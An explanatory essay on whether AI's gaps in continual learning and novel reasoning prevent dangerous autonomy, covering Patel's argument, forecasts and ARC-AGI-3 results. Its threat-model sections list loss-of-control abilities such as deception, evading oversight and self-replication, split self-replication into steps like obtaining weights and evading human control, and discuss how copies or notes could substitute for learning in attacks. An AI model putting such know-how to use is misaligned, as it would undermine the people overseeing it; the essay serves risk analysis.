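# Do AI's gaps in continual learning and novel reasoning block dangerous autonomy?

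## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Dangerous autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue, over time and without human direction, a course of action that causes serious harm or is hard to stop. In 2025 several writers argued that AI systems lack people's ability to learn on the job, learn from little experience, and reason about unfamiliar problems. Dwarkesh Patel, in a widely read version of the argument, said the missing ability is learning on the job. If these writers are right, AI may stay short of dangerous autonomy for years, however well it does on exams or at writing software. But if they described only the systems of 2025, or if a machine can do serious harm without these abilities, the gaps offer much less protection than they seem to.

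### Training, and why it stops at release

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called weights, which are set in training and determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, as can automatic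 checks in fields such as mathematics and programming.

After that, developers normally stop changing the weights, so correcting a chatbot in conversation doesn't alter them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's survey of the problem, gives two main reasons for keeping the weights fixed. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training abruptly overwrites what the network stored in its weights before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large models. The other reason is safety. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it bad behavior, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training.

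Most systems keep their weights fixed in use because constant updating is expensive and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own store of skills. A single set of weights also serves millions of people with different histories and needs, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in discussing personalization. A lesson that helps one firm may therefore be wrong for another.

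A model's weights are "frozen" only between updates. Developers update models in batches, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rounds of further fine-tuning that add abilities without repeating pre-training. A developer's models therefore improve from year to year, but a copy working on a particular job does not get better at it by changing its weights.

### Learning within a session, and carrying it forward

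A model with fixed weights can adapt to the text it is currently working with, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if someone pastes in three invoices with the same layout and asks for a fourth, the model will usually match that layout without retraining.

The working text, or context window, has a size limit measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is roughly 25 novels. A bigger window helps only partly, because the more text it holds, the less accurately a model recalls any given part, an effect engineers call context rot. When the session ends, the model loses both the text and whatever it picked up from it.

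Engineers work around these limits with scaffolding, also called a harness, which is the software around a model that controls its inputs, storage and access to tools. A model with enough scaffolding to plan, use tools and pursue a goal through many steps is called an agent.

Compaction, one job of scaffolding, replaces a long working history with a shorter record so that the model can keep going. Anthropic's *Compaction*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, describes the process. When the working text passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary of the state of the task, the next steps and anything it has learned. The software then drops everything before the summary, and the model continues from there. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide for programmers, calls the summary lossy by design. It may omit a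 detail that looks trivial when the model writes it but matters later.

Unlike the working text, notes survive the end of a session. The same guide describes a research agent comparing eight organisms used to study aging. The agent's documents total about 329,000 tokens, well into the range where recall suffers. If the agent finds in its first session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate and writes that to a file, it can build on the finding in its second session instead of rediscovering it. Transformer compares such an agent to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

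In at least one experiment, notes substantially improved a model whose weights never changed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored verdicts on its past work, and corrections to it, in an external memory. With the model Mistral Large, its success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed collection, and the memory let it solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Someone or something had to supply the verdicts, and an agent acting alone would have to get them from what happens as it works.

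Anthropic reported earlier, in September 2025, that notes combined with automatic clearing of stale text improved performance on an internal search test by 39%. Clearing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the gain came from clearing, not from the notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for memory as a way to learn, but concedes that in a large, unmanaged store the agent retrieves irrelevant entries, bad entries pollute the rest, and lessons from one kind of task hurt performance on another.

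### Three different gaps

Continual learning means improving through experience after release and keeping the improvement. A person does the same when, as a new bookkeeper, they find out in the first month that one supplier tends to bill twice and still check for it a year later without a reminder.

Specialists disagree about whether a model that improves by keeping good notes is learning continually. The organizers of the *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026), held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, count prompting, retrieval, memory and tools as only apparent adaptation, and reserve the word "genuine" for learning inside the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, by contrast, argues that an agent can take in feedback and refine its strategies through memory while its weights stay fixed. Where the learning is stored matters for oversight,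 because people can read notes far more easily than weights. For danger, the first question is whether the behavior improves and stays improved, and the definition above allows for either kind of storage. Researchers separate this improvement from ability the system already had by computing its gain, which is its score with past experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests in six fields, uses a measure of this kind.

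Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per unit of experience. A teenager becomes a passable driver after a few dozen hours of practice. A learner that needed fifty thousand hours to reach the same standard would be far less sample-efficient.

Novel reasoning is solving problems whose rules were not in the training data, so the solver has to work them out on the spot. It is like learning a board game without the rulebook by trying a few moves and watching what happens. ARC-AGI-3, a test built on this idea, scores action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs to work out and finish an unfamiliar task.

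A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Social media feeds learn continually, adjusting to each user as they go, but they learn little from each click and rely on an enormous number of them. Leonard reasons shrewdly about clues he has never seen before but forgets his conclusions minutes later. A language model can pick up a new invoice layout from three examples, which is excellent sample efficiency, but it retains none of it the next day.

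Progress on one gap can still help with another. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats updating a model's weights as slow learning and updating its working text as fast learning, and does both together. On reasoning tasks, this was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the weights alone, and it caused less forgetting.

### What dangerous autonomy may require

There is no agreed list of the abilities involved in dangerous autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest, with seven abilities relevant to loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The seven are pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles, deception, inferring what people believe, awareness of their own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and making copies of themselves. *Assessing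 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of eight properties that overlaps heavily with these seven and adds self-preservation, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes) and goal misgeneralization (drawing the wrong goal from training).

Neither list includes continual learning, sample efficiency or novel reasoning. These three gaps protect people only if something on the lists requires a missing ability, and that has to be argued separately for each harm.

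Dangerous autonomy is a lower bar than loss of control, since a system might do serious harm and still have an off switch. Four abilities seem most likely to bear on it:

- acting for days without losing the thread
- gaining access or resources, such as accounts, money or computers
- recovering from setbacks
- adapting to people who respond, for instance a security team that notices an intrusion and changes the passwords

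Self-replication is an example of how these combine. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, splits it into obtaining the model's own weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring the money or computing power to run the copies, and keeping hold of those machines while evading human control for extended periods. An inability to learn would probably hinder the last part most, because the system would have to work against people for a long time.

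Besides ability, a dangerously autonomous system must have some tendency to use that ability harmfully, and people must have deployed the system somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

Published assessments of this question go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence from before December 2025, which showed that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Uuk and colleagues published their review in October 2026, but the 19 studies it covers tested systems available up to mid-2025. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored high on external validity, the degree to which a laboratory result holds in real use, so a failure in an artificial test is no safer a guide to real behavior than a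 success.

A scalar risk model estimates danger from a single quantity, such as an index score, training compute or prediction loss. It works only to the extent that this quantity tracks the abilities that matter for harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged" and hard to assess with a single metric.

### When a gap blocks a harm

The test that follows comes from none of these works. It is a way of sorting the evidence, and readers who would sort it differently can apply their own rule to the same cases. A gap blocks a harm only if:

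- (a) the harm needs the missing ability;
- (b) nothing else can stand in for that ability, such as notes, many copies or more compute; and
- (c) the gap stays open while the other abilities arrive.

A gap that meets all three conditions is load-bearing: without the missing ability the harm cannot happen, whatever the system's other strengths.

Need is the easiest condition to assume without checking. A system that steals a database over a weekend does not need to get better at stealing databases over the next year. But ruining a company's finances without the staff suspecting anything might well require the kind of local knowledge that a human employee builds up over months.

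Most of the disagreement is about substitutes. In a fraud that runs for months, the system must remember what each victim has said, and a file of notes can do that. Many copies can make up for slow learning when attempts are easy to make and failures go unnoticed: if a thousand copies each try something different, one success may be enough. More compute can make up for it when a developer can simulate the task and let a model practice far more often than any person could. All of these substitutes get weaker when the opponent is watching. If every failed attempt alerts the defenders, extra copies help less, and so does practice against last week's defenses. The ability to learn a lot from a few tries would then be hard to replace. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who holds that for AI in general, scaling up existing systems will produce something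 indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free".

Slow progress on closing a gap can make it matter more while it lasts, because other capabilities keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the length of software task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a gap that stays open for fourteen months ends up holding back a system that can handle tasks four times as long as at the start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it looks. If so, (c) is the condition most likely to fail.

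Three verdicts are possible. The gap *blocks* the harm when all three conditions hold and there is no evidence that the gap is closing. It *delays* the harm when the harm requires the ability but the available substitutes are slow, expensive or unreliable, or when the gap is closing but will close only after the other abilities arrive. It *makes little difference* when the harm does not require the ability, when a cheap substitute already exists, or when the gap closes before the other abilities arrive.

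Whether a gap blocks a harm or only delays it is a matter of judgment, because any block might turn out to be a long delay. Each verdict also applies only to one harm at one date. The same gap could block a year-long campaign against an alert government but make little difference to a theft that takes an afternoon.

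## Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 argument that learning on the job is the missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers at length on his podcast, and by mid-2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help him produce it. He had them tidy automatic transcripts, look for clips worth posting, and draft essays with him one passage at a time. Language models should be good at these jobs, which are short, self-contained, and have text as both input and output. Patel rated the models five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but he complained that they stayed at five. In June, he turned this complaint into a forecast in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

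### The argument, step by step

Patel's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models don't improve this way. Users get the abilities a model has at release, and anything it picks up during a session disappears at the end.
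3. Nothing available to users makes up for this. Better instructions, written summaries and extra rounds of training all fall short of what an employee learns by doing the job.
4. So the models of mid-2025 could not do most office jobs, even though they could do many of the tasks in them, and more data on each task would not change this much.

Patel argues from his own staff that people are valuable because they learn on the job. His editors became very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him, and nobody had to design a training program for each part of their work. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is uneven. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), he points out that employers wait years for a return on some new hires, and that an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Few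 firms have put that much effort into getting one model to do one job.

The claim that models forget between sessions is close to a plain description of how they work, and Patel grants that they learn within a session. When he drafts an essay with a model, its suggestions for about the first four paragraphs are bad, and he rewrites them. After that its suggestions are good because it has his rewrites to work from, but he has to start over in the next session.

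Patel argues that notes can't substitute for practice, using the example of a child learning the saxophone. Normally she blows into it, listens and adjusts. Patel imagines a teacher who instead gives a student one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel thinks no notes, however good, would teach anyone the saxophone this way, and that users of language models have no other way to teach them.

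Written notes are a poor way to teach the saxophone, because much of the skill is in the lips and fingers and nobody can write it down. Most office work is easier to describe. Patel concedes that summaries should be less brittle in software engineering, where the work is already text. But even there, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimization he had worked hard on with it, because the summary it wrote during compaction left out the reason for the change.

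Mowshowitz thinks ordinary ingenuity would fix most of this. A programmer can explain an optimization in a comment next to the code, where the agent will see it before removing anything. A writer can start each session with a set of his past rewrites. Unlike the saxophone teacher, a user can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as he likes, with hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes and any software tools the student needs. Mowshowitz had not built these fixes and said he didn't know whether the code comments would work yet. The *Learning on the Job* experiment with stored verdicts supports his view for tasks where someone can say clearly whether the work was right. It is weaker evidence about taste, which is most of what Patel wanted from an editor.

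A longer context window could replace learning on the job more plausibly than notes could, because six months of experience might fit inside it. Patel took this up a year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He objects partly because of the memory required. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, uses 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes. Training stores only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of training text, some 35 million times less. Patel thinks this compression does more than save memory, because people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting the details. However, he doesn't regard memory as the fundamental obstacle, and he expects engineers to find a method between these two extremes.

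The remaining substitute for learning on the job is more reinforcement learning. Patel objects that someone would have to build a separate practice environment for each small part of a job, and he doubts that models will soon be able to build good ones themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI learning differs from human learning only in degree.

Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on Patel's podcast that collecting data on one office task after another would automate such work within five years, even if progress stalled. Mowshowitz expects even stalled models to have a transformational impact, because firms would rebuild their work around what the models can do. He and Patel disagree less about the models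 than about how much employers will adapt to them. The 25% figure is a guess that nobody can test, because progress did not stop.

### What Patel's dates measure

Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that can do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill out the form and file it. He would take the same bet on 2032 for an AI that learns on the job, in any white-collar role, as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would.

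Only the 2032 bet is about continual learning. The 2028 bet depends on how quickly developers can train models to use a computer, which Patel expected to be slow for other reasons. A model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right. Developers have no computer-use training data comparable to the internet's text. Ideas that look simple in hindsight also take a long time to work out. Patel's example was the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

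Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates. He argued that tax preparation breaks down into small steps that a person or another AI can check, and that human accountants are not hard to match, since a prestigious firm once left out his city tax. He also thought developers had needed only about four months to build o1 once they knew the idea worked, and had spent most of the two years coming up with the idea and committing to it.

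Patel had a separate reason to think AGI would come either this decade or much later. Developers had been increasing the compute used to train the leading systems more than fourfold each year, but limits on chips, power and money would prevent this from continuing past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply.

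### From "not yet a good employee" to "not yet dangerous"

Patel was writing about AI's value to employers. His one remark on safety was that his forecasts were so uncertain that it still made sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, an outcome he called "totally plausible". A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people in most fields and pursues goals its makers did not intend.

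He also thought that an AI that could learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent, even with no further improvement in its algorithms. Its copies would be doing different jobs across the economy and could merge what they learned, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once.

So Patel does not himself go from "AI can't hold down a job" to "AI can't do much harm." In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people who make a similar inference. They hold that language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander calls this a popular objection but doesn't name anyone who draws that conclusion. He names two skeptics, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, but only for the view that the field went wrong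 with language models.

Concluding from a gap in on-the-job learning that AI can't be dangerously autonomous requires a further premise, roughly that a system that can't do a whole job can't do serious harm. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel stresses that a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgment and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day. One problem with the premise is that, although a manager can't hire someone who does only sixty of these things, an AI agent trying to cause harm, or a person directing it, can stick to the sixty. Breaking into computers is also mostly software work, the field where Patel thought written summaries worked best.

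An attacker also has less need than Patel for a model that improves. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the model could not get better over time or learn his preferences. A model that succeeded at half of its attempted break-ins would be a disaster for its targets even if it never improved, though this argument is weaker when defenders are watching.

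The inference holds up better for harms that resemble a career. In June 2026 Patel listed some skills that developers can't easily train into a model: building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably, and helping a candidate win an election. Nobody can run an election a thousand times in parallel to see which move worked, and the result may take months or years to arrive. Gaining and keeping political power is much more like these skills than like writing code. The missing ability probably delays harms that require winning over particular people for years. But calling it a block would be too strong, because Patel himself leaves open whether training on enough varied tasks would produce a general agent that picks up such skills within a session.

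Patel said in December 2025 that models were getting more impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists had. He took AI companies' revenue as the better guide to ability, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and the companies were earning about a ten-thousandth of that. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether AI can replace staff but a poor guide to danger, because a model that could find a serious flaw in a bank's software might earn its developer very little by doing so.

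At least one skeptic forecasts the two questions separately. Patel, introducing a debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029.

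### How quickly the gap could close

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the June 2025 essay in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's date for AI that can do taxes. Their one serious disagreement was about learning on the job. Kokotajlo gave AI a 50% chance of learning this way by the end of 2028, four years ahead of Patel's date. He reasoned that superhuman AI programmers would speed up and then fully automate research on algorithms, so an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 would come later in 2028.

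Kokotajlo also thought developers could proceed without an elegant solution. In *AI 2027*, they add another round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. The method is clumsy at first, and a better one replaces it during 2027. A system that learns from its mistakes once a week doesn't learn the way a person does, but it might come close enough for many purposes, including harmful ones.

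In his December 2025 essay, Patel rejected the idea that automated researchers would find the algorithm behind general intelligence. He compared it to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. People have looked for that algorithm for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that a million copies of a system without a child's ability to learn would find it.

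He also made a new argument, based on what AI companies were buying. They were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they weren't. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel argued that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for one lab's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

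The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company might well pay to train its models on Excel in 2025 while expecting them to learn such skills on their own in 2028, because it can sell the skill in the meantime. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once for everyone. His argument is stronger for skills specific to one firm, because the same training can't serve millions of customers.

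Patel's view of how AI would gain continual learning changed more than his dates did. In June 2025 he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI once someone solved continual learning, though with plenty of warning from broken early versions. By December he no longer expected a single moment when it would be solved. He thought the closest precedent was in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers were still improving. He expected that a company would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years, a range that includes his old date of 2032.

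Patel no longer expected the first company to make progress on continual learning to gain a runaway lead, for three reasons. Rivals would work out how the new feature worked and copy it. Learning from use would bring diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. And earlier advantages expected to snowball, such as having the most users, had done little to reduce competition. By August 2026 he was less sure. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he predicted that returns to being ahead would accelerate, because the best model attracts the most demanding work and learns the most from it. Both could be true if the early gains are large and then level off, but the risk of one company pulling away depends on which effect is bigger.

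A gradual arrival gives people time to notice what is happening. It also means that "5 to 10 years" is the wrong number to rely on for safety, because it is the time until AI learns as well as a person. A particular harm may require much less learning ability, so the relevant date is when AI can learn well enough to cause that harm.

People inside Anthropic expected this sooner. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems" and cited "some evidence", but Transformer reports no details of it. Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher there, went further and predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. Amodei and Douglas could see unpublished research, but they also work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. With a month of 2026 left, Douglas's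 prediction looks too early. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from late November, Patel (2026) still wrote of basic learning abilities that models lack.

Alexander answers the skeptics by supposing that AGI does need a breakthrough as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual form, if *A* years have passed since the last such breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *A* / (*A* + *t*). The median wait is therefore *A*, or nine years, and there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough within *A*/3, or three years. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. People who expect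 language models to be enough also think AGI will take roughly three to five years.

The result depends heavily on the start date. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago, and counting from then, the same formula gives a 25% chance of a solution within about twelve years and a median wait of 35. Alexander would probably reply that few people worked on the problem for most of that time, since he treats the formula as an upper limit for a field growing as fast as AI. He adds that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method as soon as it works, whereas ChatGPT came about five years after the transformer. The formula is too crude to predict a date, but it does show that an ability that needs a breakthrough is not necessarily far away.

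### Patel's change of mind in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Patel was still making his 2025 argument, with the same saxophone example. In June he forecast that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a full week, get a thumbs up or thumbs down, and carry the lessons of a good week back into its weights. He also said it had been hard to teach AI to use a computer because Amazon will block a thousand bots trying out its checkout page, whereas a thousand copies of a model can practice on the same piece of software code. He thought this might soon become easier, once AI could build convincing copies of such websites to practice on.

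Patel later changed his mind about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published on November 13, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He thought this would happen through AI taking over AI research and a great deal of progress following in a single year, a scenario he had found very implausible eleven months earlier.

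Mathematics did much to persuade Patel, because an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that the system had solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because companies care whether a training recipe works, not whether it deepens anyone's understanding.

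He also cited evidence from inside the companies. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly thanks to AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These findings are good evidence that AI speeds up research, but weaker evidence that it can do research unaided, since a person has already decided what to work on when a task is well-scoped.

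Patel made the new forecast without giving up his premises. In his reply to objections, he said that GPT-6, OpenAI's model, can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still thought AI was worse than people at almost everything, but he now thought AI research was one of the exceptions, because it offers many things to measure, and that whatever automated researchers discover will improve AI in general. On this view, the inability to learn on the job doesn't protect against a system that is good enough at research to remove that inability.

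If Patel's new forecast is right, the 2032 date he bet on in 2025 for learning on the job is at least two years too late, since the best human experts learn on the job. His 2028 date for taxes could still be about right. Kokotajlo has also moved his forecast earlier and, according to Patel, expects superintelligence in 2027. Nathan Lambert, who had told Transformer's readers that scaling would deliver human-like learning for free, has not made a similar shift. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, but that this won't make them "dramatically different in nature".

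The disagreement now is mostly about whether AI can do the research that would give it the missing abilities. Cindy Wu objected to Patel on X that a system can improve on a metric only after someone defines one it can't game, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answered that good metrics already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before and how fast a system masters a video game it has never played. He noted that people still learn new games much faster than AI does.

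## ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems

One metric Patel offered Wu was how fast a system masters a video game it has never played. ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar, using 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players score well by working out each game in few moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, but in September a model scored 99.9%.

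Part of that jump came from a better model and the rest from a change to the scaffolding. The scaffolding's share shows how much software around the model can make up for the ability it lacks.

### What the ARC series measures

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation, started the series in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A chess program's skill after practicing on millions of games isn't evidence that it could learn a newly invented game.

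The foundation counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything that people can learn, and just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. The test's designers look for puzzles that untrained people can solve and AI can't. As long as they can find some, AI is not general by the foundation's definition. But solving every puzzle in one set doesn't show that a model is general, because it may still fail at something the set leaves out.

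ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, uses colored grids. The solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so memorizing old tasks doesn't help. General knowledge doesn't help either, beyond basics such as that objects persist and that one shape can sit inside another. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks, mostly by having a program try combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, made progress. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its tasks require longer chains of reasoning. They take a person about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the first test.

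Both tests eventually stopped being useful, and the designers suspect that models had in effect practiced for them. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on millions of the results. As evidence, the designers cite a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's numbering of the colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. They therefore deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones.

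### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. It has to try things, work out the rules from what changes, guess the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

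The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they avoid games that resemble existing ones. They consider two of their own games too similar if a single program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate programs together.

They then tried the games on 486 members of the public, who earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session at a testing center in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, not to what a typical person can solve. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs, in *How enabling two settings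 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

### How a run is scored

The score rests on action efficiency. For each level, the formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is:

S = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of moves the AI made and *h* is the human baseline. To get the baseline, the designers rank everyone who finished the level by how many moves they needed and take the middle person's total, or the higher of the middle two totals. Only moves that act on the game count, so thinking does not add to *a*.

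Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 moves and a model takes 40. The ratio is 0.75, and its square is about 0.56, so the model gets 56% for the level. With 60 moves it would get 25%. The squaring is there to punish a player who gets through by trying everything. The harness ends the run at five times the baseline, 150 moves in this case, so a model that does finish gets at least 4%. The 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from swamping the rest. (The designers put the most a level can earn at 115%, although squaring the capped ratio, as the formula does, would give 132%.)

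Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. If the 56% above came on level four, it would add 15 of a possible 27 points to the game's score. A game's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed, and the final score is the average over all the games.

A model that finished every level with 1.8 times the human number of moves would score about 30%, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that the model solved 30% of the games. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score less than 7%. The models of March 2026 scored far lower.

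The foundation made the scoring more forgiving soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline in March was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model got no credit for beating it.

### The scores from March to November 2026

The table lists official results by date. Those for March come from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize published those for April to June with its notes on individual models, and those from July onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

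| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.20% |
| March | Grok-4.20 | xAI | 0.10% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.18% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.78% |
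| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 99.95% |
| September 21 | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 10.05% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.81% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 100.00% |

Chollet wrote in February that he expected models to max out the test in about a year, or sooner if the big companies targeted it directly. Models maxed it out in less than six months.

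In June ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, as it explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The bigger change came in September, when it began testing models in a second harness. The near-perfect OpenAI scores come from that harness.

Opus 5's result in July came before the second harness and looks like a real gain in reasoning. ARC Prize noted in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it had time to run only one effort setting, but the model still finished five public games that no model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it played four of the five at or above human level and translated the puzzles into algebra, writing its own equations for reflections.

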